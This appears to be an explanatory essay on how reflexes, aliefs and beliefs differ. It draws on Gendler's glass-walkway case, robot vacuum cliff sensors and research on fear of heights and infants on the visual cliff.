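# Reflex or belief? Fear of heights, hard-wired robots and the tests that tell them apart

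## Reflex, belief and desire: how the same behaviour can have different causes

People, animals and machines sometimes act as if they believed something they do not believe, and philosophers and psychologists have devised tests to tell when this happens. For example, a hiker on a cliff path and a robot vacuum cleaner at the top of a staircase both look careful from a distance when they back away from the edge. The hiker steps back because she believes she would fall if she went on, and she does not want to fall. The robot reverses because sensors on its underside no longer detect light from the floor, which triggers a retreat.

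The difference shows when a floor is safe but dark. According to iRobot's support page *Error 6. Roomba® 500*, a Roomba's cliff sensors sometimes register a dark surface as a drop, and the robot then backs away or spins and reports an error. Roborock, a rival manufacturer, describes the same fault in *Why does robot cleanner refuse to clean the dark carpet?* and adds that owners cannot switch the sensors off. A hiker who mistook a shadow for a crevasse could prod it with a stick and walk on, but nobody can show these robots that the floor is safe. iRobot advises owners to fence off the dark area instead.

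People do not always behave like the hiker. A visitor on a safe glass walkway may tremble and back away while believing herself safe. Similarly, a robot with hard-wired responses, built in by its designer, may act as if it had beliefs, desires or fears without having any. How far the analogy holds depends partly on what "belief", "desire" and "fear" mean.

### Reflex, representation, belief, desire

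A reflex is a response that a given kind of stimulus triggers directly, whatever the organism or machine wants or believes. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the tap stretches the thigh muscle, a sensory nerve cell carries a signal to the spinal cord, and a motor nerve cell there makes the muscle contract. Dong and Chen (2022), in *Deweyan Reflex Arc*, call this the simplest type of reflex, because most reflex pathways have another nerve cell between the sensory and the motor one. The leg kicks even if the patient knows the tap is coming and wants to keep it still.

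Physiologists do not all use "reflex" this way. Prochazka et al. (2000) hoped to agree on a meaning but ended up with five different analyses. Reflexes are usually described as stimulus-bound, hard to suppress, predictable, simple and innate, yet even the knee jerk fits this description only roughly. Its strength varies with how ready the person is to move, and training can change it. "Directly" therefore cannot mean "always in the same way". On the definition used here, the knee jerk is a reflex because the patient's conviction that there is no reason to kick does nothing to prevent the kick.

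A representation is an inner state that stands for how things are and can be wrong about it. On the most widely held view, beliefs are a familiar example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes belief as, roughly, the attitude people have when they take something to be the case. People can believe something without reflecting on it or even paying attention to it. Most people believe that they have heads, for example, but seldom think about it.

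A belief also responds to evidence and guides behaviour together with other beliefs and desires. Suppose a woman hears pattering on the roof, concludes that it is raining and fetches an umbrella. If she then looks out and sees a neighbour's hose spraying the roof, she puts the umbrella back. To fetch it in the first place, she also had to believe that umbrellas keep water off and want to stay dry. Someone who enjoys getting wet could also believe that it is raining and leave the umbrella where it is.

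A desire moves a person towards an outcome by whatever means she believes will work. If the umbrella is missing, the woman may take a raincoat or wait indoors, whereas the knee jerk has no such substitutes. Desires also differ from beliefs when they do not match the world. If it is pouring, the woman is mistaken if she believes that it is dry, but not if she merely wants it to be. Kissine (2007) reports that the philosopher John Searle places the fault for such a mismatch with the mind in the case of a belief and with the world in the case of a desire.

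### Three distinctions that run together

Where a response came from, whether it uses a representation, and whether that representation is a belief are three separate questions. We therefore need one argument to get from the claim that a response is built in to the claim that nothing inside the agent stands for anything, and another to conclude that the agent has no belief.

A learned response need not come from a belief. Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist, trained dogs to salivate at the ticking of a metronome by pairing it with food. Pavlov explained this learned response as one more reflex, and Chirimuuta (2021), in *Reflex theory, cautionary tale*, notes that he posited no higher mental structures to control it. Salivation alone does not show whether the dogs also expected food. Human habits are a clearer example. During a power cut, people walk into a dark room and press the light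 switch after years of practice, even though they know the light will not come on.

A built-in mechanism can still represent something. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets align the bacteria with a field that slopes downwards, so they swim down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water, which is toxic to them. Dretske held that an organism represents that something is so when one of its subsystems is in a certain state, and the subsystem's function is to enter that state only if that thing is so. The bacteria meet this condition. They can also be wrong, since a bar magnet in the right position would send them up into the oxygen.

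This standard is easy to meet. The stretch sensors in the thigh muscle arguably meet it too, in which case even the knee jerk uses a representation, and denying that would require a stricter definition. The vacuum cleaner's cliff sensor may also qualify, provided that a function assigned by a designer counts as much as one produced by evolution. The sensor would then be misrepresenting the floor on a dark rug.

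This does not mean that the bacteria have beliefs. Dretske thought belief required a whole set of such systems, integrated with one another, acquired in part by associative learning and ready to guide behaviour. He regarded the question of how rich the set must be as largely a matter of terminology. Humans also have representations that are not beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* gives the example of someone who looks down a railway line, shuts her eyes and keeps a vivid image of the rails meeting in the distance, though she does not believe that they meet.

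Calling a robot's state "hard-wired" describes its origin but leaves open what kind of state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical machine that stores a sentence in its internal code meaning that water is H2O, and retrieves it whenever it is relevant, for instance to answer a question about chemistry. A designer could have put that sentence there. If the machine also drew conclusions from it, relied on it in planning and dropped it when the evidence contradicted it, the state would do much of what a belief does, even though it was built in.

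### Why one action proves little

We can infer what an agent wants from its behaviour only if we know what it believes, and vice versa. The guiding idea in *How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett, 1991) is that an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants. Bennett calls this idea triangular; its three corners are belief, desire and behaviour, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

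A single action fits many pairs of belief and desire, so an interpreter who is free to adjust both can explain any behaviour. The hiker may have stepped back because she believes the edge may crumble and wants to stay alive, because she believes the rock is solid and wants to get the whole valley into a photograph, or because she wants to leap across to the next ledge and believes she needs a run-up. In Bennett's deliberately absurd example, an animal screams as an eagle approaches, and someone proposes that it wanted to eat the eagle and thought the scream would make the bird fall dead.

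Bennett finds two limits on this freedom. An animal's beliefs have to connect with its surroundings and with what its senses can pick up. Its desires stay fairly constant, and when they change, an observer can usually find out why. For example, an animal stops looking for food once it has eaten its fill. The observer can use these limits only by watching the animal on many occasions. Bennett says that if she sees only one episode, she can only guess what would have happened on the others.

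The scream may also involve no belief or desire, since an innate or acquired disposition to scream whenever a dark patch appears in a clear sky would explain that one scream just as well. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, points out that even a thermostat fits a belief-desire explanation: it "wants" the room warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will make it so, and closes the switch. He rejects this description as false because a single simple mechanism explains everything the thermostat does. The fact that we can describe an agent's behaviour in terms of belief and desire is therefore very weak evidence that it has either. Bennett proposes varying the circumstances to see whether the response follows the stimulus or the evidence.

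### What philosophers require for belief

Representationalists hold that believing something requires an inner representation with that content, playing the right role. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, calls this probably the dominant model in recent academic philosophy, though he favours a rival. In Jerry Fodor's version, the representation is a sentence in an inner "language of thought", and it counts as a belief only if it is available for drawing conclusions and working out how to get what one wants. To tell whether a robot believes that there is a drop ahead, a representationalist therefore has to know what goes on inside it.

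Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as though it were so. The usual reference is Gilbert Ryle's work of 1949. Someone who believes that the ice is thin tends to keep off it, to say so if asked, and to show surprise if a lorry drives across. No single one of these is essential, since a person may have reasons to keep quiet or take the risk. The umbrella example began as a difficulty for this view, when Roderick Chisholm argued in 1957 that nobody can say what a person who believes it is raining will do without mentioning her other beliefs and desires. Many later dispositionalists accept this, and they count dispositions to feel, such as private surprise, along with dispositions to act. They think the inner workings of the head matter only because they support this pattern of dispositions.

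Interpretationists focus on how an observer could interpret a system's pattern of behaviour. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, starts from systems whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. On his developed view, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is hard to predict from its physics or design but falls into a fairly simple pattern once an observer treats it as a rational agent. He accepts that a sufficiently good chess machine would then have beliefs. Donald Davidson's requirements are much stricter. He holds that a believer is a being whose behaviour an interpreter could in principle make sense of as rational speech. He also argued that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, which in turn requires language. On his view, animals without language therefore have no beliefs.

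These views disagree most sharply about whether behaviour alone can settle what an agent believes. The answer determines how much we could learn about a robot from any behavioural test.

### The reflex as an explanation of behaviour

The idea that a body can act sensibly without its owner willing it goes back at least to the seventeenth century. In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649), Descartes compares a living body to a wound-up watch and a dead one to the same watch when it is broken. His best example is the blink. If a friend playfully thrusts a hand at our eyes, we find it hard not to shut them, even though we know he will take care not to hurt us. Descartes concludes that the body's machinery closes the eyes, rather than the soul, because they close against the soul's will. The visitor on the glass walkway likewise reacts despite knowing that they are safe.

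Descartes left room in human beings for a soul that thinks and chooses. He argued that animals show no sign of one, because they never use words or other signs to declare a thought, and because their skill at one task does not carry over to an open-ended range of new situations. Many readers think he concluded that animals are mindless automata, although some commentators dispute this. Dong and Chen point out that Descartes did not use the word "reflex", and some historians credit the idea to the English physician Thomas Willis, who in 1664 described sensory impressions as reflected back into movement, like light.

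Experiments on headless animals then linked the idea to the spinal cord. *The History of Reflexes Part 1* (Clarac, 2005) describes experiments that the Edinburgh physician Robert Whytt published in 1751. A decapitated frog still drew in its legs when stimulated, but it went limp and stopped reacting once Whytt had destroyed its spinal cord with a fine needle. So the cord could turn a sensation into a movement without the brain. In the 1830s Marshall Hall drew a firm boundary, placing reflexes in the spinal cord and everything mental above it.

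This boundary was soon challenged. Headless frogs make movements that look suited to a purpose, and in the 1850s the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger took this to show that the spinal cord has psychic powers of its own. Hermann Lotze argued that the same movements, though complex, come from nervous connections laid down earlier, and that the frog has only a small stock of them. His appeal to how little else the frog could do is an early version of an argument that later tests of animal minds used repeatedly.

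Ivan Sechenov went to the other extreme in *Reflexes of the Brain* (1863), arguing that voluntary acts are also reflexes, set off by stimuli that may lie far in the past. The tsarist authorities threatened to burn the book and prosecute him. From 1903 onwards, Pavlov's work on learned reflexes, which he called conditioned reflexes, made the programme look workable, because learning could add to the small inborn stock of reflexes without limit. In 1929 the American psychologists Clark Hull and H. D. Baernstein wrote that a growing number of researchers saw the conditioned reflex as the basis of "the entire mental life". They proposed to test the theory by building a machine that worked on this principle and finding out how much it could learn. Charles Sherrington treated the reflex as the basic unit of the nervous system's coordinating work in his 1906 book, but he never extended the theory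 to the whole of the mind. Skinner (1931) reduced the concept to "an observed correlation of stimulus and response", which left open what lay between the two.

As early as 1896, the philosopher John Dewey objected that stimulus and response are phases of one continuous activity and that theorists had wrongly separated them. The most damaging evidence came from laboratory work, which the neurologist Kurt Goldstein brought together in 1934. Reflexes that were supposed to be fixed turned out to vary. The knee jerk changed with posture and attention, and the patch of skin from which Sherrington could set off a dog's scratching shifted from day to day. Pavlov had needed a special building to keep footsteps and street noise from upsetting his results. Chirimuuta thinks the theory probably died because it failed to produce and control behaviour reliably, which was its own practical standard. Neuroscientists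 have not trained in it for decades. They still study the knee jerk and the blink, but they no longer claim that everything else an animal does is made up of such reflexes.

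## A visitor on a glass walkway: acting afraid while believing oneself safe

Knee jerks and carefully planned actions are both fairly easy to explain. Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, describes murkier cases between the two, in which people seem to move on autopilot. Much of the recent philosophical debate about these cases starts from the example of a tourist on a glass walkway.

The Grand Canyon Skywalk, which opened in March 2007, is a horseshoe-shaped glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. Visitors look down through five layers of glass. A *New York Times* reporter watched one woman grip the glass wall with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, not daring to move towards the transparent centre. In *Alief and Belief*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 2008, Gendler (2007) asked how we should describe the minds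 of the visitors who do walk out. They believe the glass will hold, but something in them reacts as though it would not.

Earlier philosophers described the same phenomenon. In the *Pensées* (1670), Blaise Pascal imagined the world's greatest philosopher standing on a plank over a precipice. The plank is wider than he needs and his reason convinces him that he is safe, but Pascal expects his imagination to prevail. David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), described a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage, who trembles when he looks down although he knows from experience that the iron will hold him. Hume attributed the trembling to habit. Experience has taught the man to connect depth with falling and falling with injury, and he carries the habit over to a case that only partly resembles the earlier ones. Hume therefore explains the trembling as learned, whereas Gendler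 allows that such reactions may also be inherited, tracing them either to a person's own experiences or to those of her ancestors.

### Four explanations that do not fit

Gendler gives several reasons for thinking that the visitor believes the walkway is safe. The visitor says so when asked, would bet on it, and draws conclusions from it. Her behaviour as a whole also fits this belief, except for her trembling and her urge to retreat. Gendler considers four familiar ways in which behaviour can fail to match belief.

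Neither deception nor self-deception fits the visitor's case. A poker player with a winning hand may look worried to mislead the others, but the visitor is not trying to fool anybody. A mother who cannot face the fact that her son has committed a crime may bring herself to see him as innocent, and she will then resist admitting his guilt. The visitor, by contrast, readily says that the glass is safe, even though her trembling conflicts with that belief.

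Doubt is harder to rule out. Someone who leaves her umbrella at home may hesitate at the door because it might rain after all, and a visitor might likewise hesitate because glass sometimes breaks. Gendler answers that nobody with even a trace of doubt would step onto the platform, but people knowingly accept small risks for a thrill. She gives a better argument later in the paper, where she imagines having to cross a glass bridge over a chasm to save her child. She is as certain of getting across as she would be if the bridge were opaque, yet she still shudders. If doubt about the bridge's strength caused the shudder, painting the glass would make no difference, since paint adds no strength. Most people would presumably find the painted bridge much easier to cross, though neither Gendler nor anyone she cites ran the experiment.

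Finally, the visitor's hesitation is not explained by her forgetting for a moment that she is safe. Visitors who really lost track of that would do something far more dramatic than hesitate. Gendler describes a similar case, in which she borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home in another city. While thanking him, she began to search her bag for the wallet to put the money in, though she reports that even then she was consciously thinking about where it was.

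### How alief works

Gendler begins her own explanation by comparing the Skywalk with a wooden back porch. On the porch, what a person sees agrees with what she believes. The sight of the boards readies her to walk, and so does her intention to cross a floor she believes is solid. On the Skywalk, she sees what looks like the edge of a cliff. The sight makes her anxious and readies her muscles to stop and back away. Her sense of balance also doesn't match what she sees, which makes her dizzy and strengthens the urge to back away. These reactions compete with her intention to walk on, so she walks haltingly.

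Gendler calls the state behind this reaction an alief. An alief typically links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, so that when one occurs the others tend to follow. On the Skywalk, these are the look of a cliff, fear, and the urge to retreat. She expresses them together as an inner outburst that ends "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" Either the surroundings or a mere thought can set off an alief, and the person may not notice it. The alief readies a movement without carrying it out, so a visitor can feel a strong pull backwards and still stay where she is.

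The visitor's reaction is therefore more than a reflex. A knee jerk involves, at most, a signal that a muscle has stretched. The visitor's fear and urge to retreat come with a state that represents the place as a cliff edge, which is wrong because there is a floor. Gendler allows that some aliefs may work at too low a level to represent anything, but in the Skywalk, one of her standard cases, the representation is part of the state.

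Gendler does not call this state a belief, because a person can have an alief without taking anything to be so. She cites an experiment in which the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues poured sugar from a shop-bought container into two bottles while the participants watched. The participants then labelled one bottle as table sugar and the other as *not* sodium cyanide and *not* poison. They were noticeably reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from the second bottle, although they did not believe that it contained cyanide and the label had invited them to imagine that it did not. The word alone apparently put them off. Gendler concludes that aliefs depend on associations, not logic, so "not poison" and "safe to consume" can produce quite different reactions in someone who knows that they amount to the same thing.

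Alief also differs from imagination. People can imagine almost anything they like, but the visitor cannot decide to stop reacting to the drop and can only get used to it by crossing many times. Her state is also harder to overcome than a superstition. The philosopher H. H. Price described people who avoid walking under ladders but do so without worrying if they are about to miss a train. He called this state half-belief and thought that people lose it when circumstances change. Gendler doubts that she could do the same on a glass bridge over a deep chasm. To catch her train she might have to cross with her eyes shut, which works only because it removes the sight that triggers the alief.

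Gendler also suggests that aliefs drive much everyday behaviour, including behaviour that agrees with people's beliefs. Part of her evidence is an experiment in which people walked more slowly to the lift after unscrambling sentences containing words such as "wrinkle" and "bingo". In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated it with automatic timing and did not find the effect, so this wider claim has weaker support than it seemed to have when she wrote. Her account of the Skywalk does not depend on the wider claim.

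### Is alief a new kind of state?

In *Against Alief*, Mandelbaum (2012) accepts that sights, feelings and urges become associated with one another, but he doubts that psychology needs a separate category for this combination. He presents Gendler with a dilemma about what aliefs contain.

If an alief represents something as being so, for instance that this bottle contains cyanide, it looks very much like a belief. Beliefs can also be unconscious or triggered by something in the surroundings, and they too bring feelings and urges, as believing that there was a tiger in your bed would. If an alief is instead only a string of associated ideas, such as cyanide, danger and avoidance, it cannot explain why Rozin's participants avoided the bottle and not the window or their own left feet. The same difficulty arises on the Skywalk. The woman in the newspaper report kept away from the glass centre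 and clung to the guard, so whatever state she was in linked danger to the glass and not to the guard.

Mandelbaum also argues that the supposed aliefs take part in reasoning. Fans will pay a great deal for clothing that a film star has worn, but much less once someone has washed it. Although they would not say that the cloth contains the star's essence, some such thought seems to combine with what they know about laundry, as a belief could but a mere string of associations could not. On the Skywalk, he thinks the feeling accounts for the fear and the motor response accounts for the step back, which leaves nothing for the alief as a whole to explain.

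Mandelbaum says he would change his mind if shown a state that represents something as being so and doesn't change when new evidence changes the corresponding belief. The visitor's fear looks like a good candidate, because she accepts the engineers' assurances when she speaks but still trembles. But resistance to evidence alone would not satisfy him, because ordinary beliefs can resist evidence too. He points to doomsday cults whose members grew more confident after the world failed to end.

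Nagel is less dismissive and raises different doubts. She notes that the sight of the drop seems to make the visitor anxious, and the anxiety then seems to hold her back. This suggests explaining the visitor's behaviour through those steps rather than through the cluster, although Nagel thinks there may be room for both. She also questions Gendler's claim that aliefs produce action without any help from desire. A defender of belief and desire could say that the visitor has an unusually inflexible desire to stay alive, so strong that she acts on it at the mere appearance of a drop. This explanation is hard to tell apart from Gendler's because we normally test whether a response depends on a desire by looking at what happens when the desire changes, and the desire to stay alive seldom changes much.

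Nagel cites work by de Jong and colleagues (2003) that raises a further difficulty for explaining phobias by aliefs. They found no significant difference between people with and without a spider phobia in how strongly they automatically associate spiders with unpleasant things. If aliefs explained the phobia, one would expect the association to be stronger in people who have it. The researchers concluded that people without the phobia manage to override the association and people with it do not. If heights are similar, knowing that two visitors have the same alief would not tell us which of them will walk out onto the glass.

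Someone who wants to explain the visitor's conflict can accuse her of irrationally holding contradictory beliefs, divide her mind into compartments that each have their own beliefs, or add a new kind of mental state. In *Believe It or Not*, Thompson (2016) worries about the third option, arguing that the reasons for adding one new kind would justify adding many more. He also thinks the existing categories cover more than their critics allow. People have implicit beliefs, which guide their actions without their having consciously considered them, and he sees nothing very mysterious in one of these conflicting with what a person claims to believe.

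These critics disagree with Gendler about how to classify the visitor's reaction, but they do not deny that it is automatic or that reassurance does little to stop it. For the comparison with robots, what we call the reaction matters less than whether having it means the visitor believes she is in danger.

### Does she also believe that she is in danger?

Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, thinks alief is real but explains less than Gendler says. She compares a visitor who steps out hesitantly with a phobic one who refuses to step out. Both say the walkway is safe and would bet on it. To test whether either also believes it is dangerous, Albahari asks how that visitor would act and feel if they did believe it, given what they want.

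The hesitant visitor has butterflies and sweaty palms, and afterwards a big grin. Someone who thought the glass might give way would feel terror and do her best to get off. Albahari therefore concludes that the hesitant visitor has only an alief that she is in danger. It makes her steps shaky, but she still chooses where to go according to her belief that she is safe. The phobic visitor acts and feels exactly as a person in danger would, except in what she says and what she would bet, so Albahari credits her with two contradictory beliefs.

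The test rests on Albahari's theory of the biological functions of the two states. On this theory, belief serves to keep track of how things are so that a creature can act successfully on its desires, while alief serves to save time by readying the body before the facts are known.

The test is less decisive for the phobic visitor than it looks. Albahari herself notes that people may leave the walkway because they dislike feeling afraid, which would not show that they think it is unsafe. Someone might refuse to step onto it for the same reason. It would help to know what the visitor does when only other people are at risk.

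Fileva and Brakel (2018), in *Just another article on Moore's paradox, but we don't believe that*, describe Luke, a man who is extremely reluctant to step onto a glass walkway, although he trusts the engineers, has watched many people cross safely and lets his own children cross. They suggest that he could say, "It is safe, but I don't believe it is." Philosophers usually regard such sentences as absurd. Fileva and Brakel argue that Luke can say it without being irrational, because the first half rests on evidence he has reasoned about and the second on a fast, automatic impression that is too compelling to ignore. They contrast him with a filmgoer who trembles at a monster but has no impulse to leave his seat. Luke's impression affects what he is willing to do, and they take this to show that he does not simply believe that the walkway is safe. But the fact that he lets his children cross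 is evidence against this reading. A father who really doubted the glass would surely keep his children off it before he worried about himself, so it seems more natural to say that Luke believes it is safe and is too frightened to cross.

According to Albahari's summary, the dispositionalist Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that a person who has many of the dispositions that go with believing the walkway is safe, but lacks many others, is somewhere between believing it and not believing it. Gendler rejects this description of her cases. She thinks it suits people who are gradually forgetting something or have not thought it through, and neither is true of the visitor.

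Albahari's objection starts from a man, Ben, who does not mind heights. His belief that the walkway is safe explains what he says, what he infers and how he bets. The phobic visitor says and infers the same things and bets the same way, so it seems arbitrary to explain this by a belief in his case but not in hers. Schwitzgebel could reply that Ben also strolls across, and that doing so is part of believing that the walkway is safe. The disagreement is then partly about the word "belief", since both sides can agree on everything each visitor would do.

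A third group of philosophers ties belief mainly to action. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, argues that a state is a belief if it guides action in the right way and is sophisticated enough, meaning that it responds to at least some evidence and combines with a fair amount of other information. On his view, what people say has no special authority. A baseball fielder can run to where the ball will come down without being able to say where that is. Stated opinions can also be slow to respond to evidence, as when a student needs several readings of a good proof before she accepts the result.

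If this is right, the trembling visitor may believe that she is in danger even though she says the opposite. Marley-Payne points out that her trembling responds to perception, since she trembles because she sees through the floor. He adds that she might stop if she jumped up and down, threw herself against the walls and saw that everything held. The first point is weak evidence of belief, because reflexes also respond to stimuli, as when a tap on the tendon causes a knee jerk. The second would be stronger evidence, but he offers it only as a possibility. Even if she did stop trembling, the jumping might have worn down her fear, as Gendler would expect, without changing her beliefs.

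An action-based account also has to explain how someone can hold two contradictory beliefs. In a comment on Marley-Payne's paper, Keith Frankish discusses a professor who sincerely defends racial equality but treats her black students as less able. He proposes that she has two kinds of belief in two largely separate systems, one working through conscious thought and the other by default. Marley-Payne replies that two systems are too few, and that people believe things relative to particular tasks. On this view, the visitor might believe the walkway is safe when she is advising a friend, but believe it is dangerous when she is standing on it.

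The ordinary visitor trembles but walks out onto the glass, and the best-supported conclusion is that she does not believe she will fall. Someone who looks only at actions can conclude the same, because walking out is also an action, and hardly anyone who expected to fall would do it. The phobic visitor who stays on the rock is harder to judge.

### From the visitor to the robot

The analogy with robots turns the visitor's case into an argument about machines:

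1. The visitor behaves as if she believed that she would fall.
2. She does not believe that she would fall.
3. So behaving as if one believed something is not enough for believing it.
4. A robot's whole repertoire might consist of behaviour of this kind.
5. So a robot's behaviour may show no belief or desire.

Premise 1 is true of only part of what the visitor does. She trembles and grips the wall like someone who expects to fall, but she also bought a ticket, walked out over the canyon and stayed there. The phobic visitor fits the premise better, but according to Albahari, she does believe that she is in danger. This is a problem for the argument, because the more completely a person behaves as if she would fall, the harder it is to deny that she believes she would.

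Premise 2 is fairly secure for the visitor who walks out onto the glass. Gendler and Albahari accept it, and even if Schwitzgebel is right, the visitor does not fully believe that she would fall. Only someone who attributes the trembling to a belief has to reject the premise.

The conclusion in step 3 is broader than the case supports. Observers discount the visitor's trembling because most of her behaviour, such as saying she is safe, betting on it and stepping out at all, shows that she believes she is safe. The case therefore shows that part of someone's behaviour can suggest a belief she does not have, but not that her behaviour as a whole could do so. A dispositionalist, who identifies belief with the whole pattern of behaviour, can accept everything Gendler says about the trembling.

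This matters for premise 4, which is about everything the robot does. The visitor's trembling stands out because it conflicts with a belief she demonstrably has. A robot vacuum cleaner that backs away from a black rug may show no such conflict. It does not bet that the rug is safe or tell another robot to go ahead. An observer therefore lacks the kind of evidence that justified discounting the visitor's retreat.

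The missing contrast could even count in favour of belief. Albahari considers a frog that snaps at a small pellet. The frog cannot judge that the pellet is not food, and it acts and feels just as it would if food were there, so she says it believes there is food. A robot might count as having a belief on similar grounds if one of its states had the function of tracking how things are. But her test also depends on how a creature feels, so a robot that feels nothing might fail it.

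A defender of the analogy can repair premise 4 by restricting it to responses that an appearance triggers directly, whatever else the agent takes to be true. A designer could build a robot that had only responses like these. But then the reason for denying that the robot has beliefs comes from knowing how it works, and the example of the visitor only makes the possibility easier to imagine. To apply the argument to a particular robot, someone would have to find out whether all its responses are of this kind.

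We also cannot infer from the visitor's case that the robot represents nothing. Her reaction includes a representation of a cliff, so a robot that resembled her in this respect would also represent the drop. Its state would still not be an alief in Gendler's sense, because Gendler takes an alief to be a state in the brain of a conscious subject.

The step to desire has even less support, since the premises are only about belief. The visitor wants to stay alive, and if the rival explanation that Nagel mentions is correct, that desire makes her tremble. Extending the argument to fear raises a similar problem. Philosophers call fear recalcitrant when it persists even though the person judges that there is no danger. The visitor's fear appears to be of this sort, and if it is, she is afraid without believing that she is in danger. Showing that a robot has no beliefs about danger would then not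 settle whether it is afraid. Concluding that it is not would require a separate reason, such as evidence that it has no feelings.

A machine with only responses triggered by appearances may still have no beliefs at all. The visitor's case is one more example of Bennett's point that a single action is weak evidence of belief, and it also suggests how his proposal to vary the circumstances might work. If the engineers found a crack and closed the walkway, that one piece of news would make her stop recommending it, call her children back and refuse to step out. But her trembling would be much the same before the news as after it. An observer can test a robot the same way, by giving it new information and seeing whether a single response changes or many change together.

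## Infants at a drop and patients with acrophobia: what produces fear of heights

The visitor is most like the robot if her fear is built in and does not depend on her beliefs. Hume doubted that such fear is built in, since he attributed the caged man's trembling to habit. Neurologists and psychologists have since measured how people react to heights, and what we call fear of heights is several reactions with different causes.

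Huppert, Wuehr and Brandt (2020), in *Acrophobia and visual height intolerance*, distinguish three grades of reaction to heights. Everyone is less steady at a height. About 28% of adults have at some time found heights distressing and worried about losing their balance or falling. This figure includes the 3% to 6% of adults who have had acrophobia, a lasting and excessive fear that doctors class as a phobia.

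### Why people sway at a height

A person standing still sways slightly all the time and uses three senses to correct the sway. The balance organs in the inner ear detect movements of the head, sensors in the muscles and joints detect changes in the body's position, and the eyes detect how the surroundings shift as the head moves. Vision helps less when the surroundings are farther away. If the head moves 2 cm to one side, an object 1 metre away shifts by about 1.1 degrees in the field of view, but one 20 metres away shifts by only about 0.06 degrees.

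In 1980 the neurologist Thomas Brandt and his colleagues used this fact to explain height vertigo. When the nearest visible objects are too far away, the eyes detect almost no movement, while the inner ear and the body's position sense still detect the sway. Vision then does little to correct the sway, so the person sways more, and the mismatch between the senses makes her dizzy. Brandt's group tested people on a tall building under construction. Their symptoms were strongest when they stood, moderate when they knelt, and absent when they lay flat and looked down. That fits the explanation, because someone lying down doesn't need to balance, though she is also less likely to fall.

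A railing at the edge of her view can give her the missing visual information, which no argument can do. Her unsteadiness is like the robot's trouble with a dark rug because both depend on what the senses or sensors can pick up.

However, fear can arise without this loss of information. In *Effects of restricted compared to free arms motion during standing and walking* (2026), healthy adolescents became more afraid of falling and felt less stable when they were just 80 cm above the ground, where the floor is still close enough for the eyes to work almost as usual.

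Two experiments help separate the effect of seeing a drop from the effect of being in danger of falling. Huppert and her co-authors describe one in which M. C. Tersteeg and colleagues had healthy people walk along a narrow walkway 3.5 metres up, sometimes replacing the view of the drop with surroundings that looked like ground level. People still walked cautiously, apparently because they knew how high they were. In 2019, Max Wuehr and colleagues used a headset to show people virtual drops of up to 100 metres. Although there was no real drop, people's balance and bodily arousal changed in ways similar to those seen at real heights.

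The headset experiment is close to a laboratory version of the Skywalk, and it supports the claim that people can react to a drop without believing they are in danger. Tersteeg's result is evidence against that claim, since the walkers' caution depended on something they believed. It also casts some doubt on Gendler's suggestion that a frightened traveller could cross a glass bridge by shutting her eyes. In people prone to height fear, closing the eyes or looking up changes the body's reactions only mildly.

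Anxiety also affects balance directly. Wuehr, Kugler and colleagues (2014), in *Balance control and anti‐gravity muscle activity during the experience of fear*, tested 16 people with height intolerance on an emergency balcony and at ground level. The more afraid they felt, the more they swayed and tensed opposing muscles in the legs and neck. Huppert and colleagues propose a vicious circle to explain this. Anxiety about falling makes a person stiffen, which makes her balance reflexes more sensitive, so she feels less steady and becomes more anxious. Reflexes are therefore part of height fear, but anxiety adjusts their strength, much as attention changes the knee jerk. People can also weaken the circle by thinking about something else, such as naming items from a category, which reduces their anxiety and improves their balance.

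### Infants on the visual cliff

If avoidance of drops were built in, infants should show it before they have had any chance to learn it. The best-known test of this is the visual cliff, which Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described in 1960. A sheet of strong glass covers a table, with a patterned surface directly beneath the glass on the shallow side and far below it on the deep side. The infant starts on a board in the middle, and the mother calls from each side in turn. Gibson and Walk tested 36 infants aged 6 to 14 months. All 27 who left the board crawled onto the shallow side at least once, and only three crawled onto the deep side.

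Chicks, rats, kittens and goats avoid the deep side too, and *Susceptibility to Fear of Heights in Bilateral Vestibulopathy* (2018) cites these experiments as evidence of an inborn pattern. The human results cannot show that the pattern is inborn, because infants have to crawl to take part and so have already had some practice in moving about.

Younger infants behave differently. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes an experimenter lowering pre-crawling six-month-olds towards the glass. The infants stretch out their hands to meet the shallow side but not the deep side, so they can evidently see the difference in depth, yet they land happily on the deep side. When infants first start to crawl, they head straight across the deep side to their mothers, and they refuse only later. Mothers report a similar change at home, where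 infants begin to avoid edges two to four weeks after they start crawling. Infants who have fallen more often are little, if any, more cautious, so falls do not explain the change.

Like the visitor on the Skywalk, an infant on the visual cliff sees a drop but feels solid glass, so it matters whether feeling the glass reassures her. Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph (2016) say in *Decisions at the Brink* that infants quickly learn that the glass holds, so experimenters can use each infant for only one trial. Anderson and colleagues reply to a similar objection by pointing out that infants tested repeatedly as they grew older came to avoid the glass, although it was always solid to the touch. Both observations may be correct, since a few minutes on the glass may persuade an infant to cross that day without stopping her wariness from growing over the following months.

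### Practice with motorised carts

Infants who crawl are usually older than those who do not, so some other development that coincides with crawling might explain their wariness of heights. *Early Experience and Emotional Development* (1992) reports that, among infants of the same age, those who had moved about by themselves were warier, and so were those who had practised only in a wheeled walker. An infant with an orthopaedic disability showed no wariness while he could not move himself.

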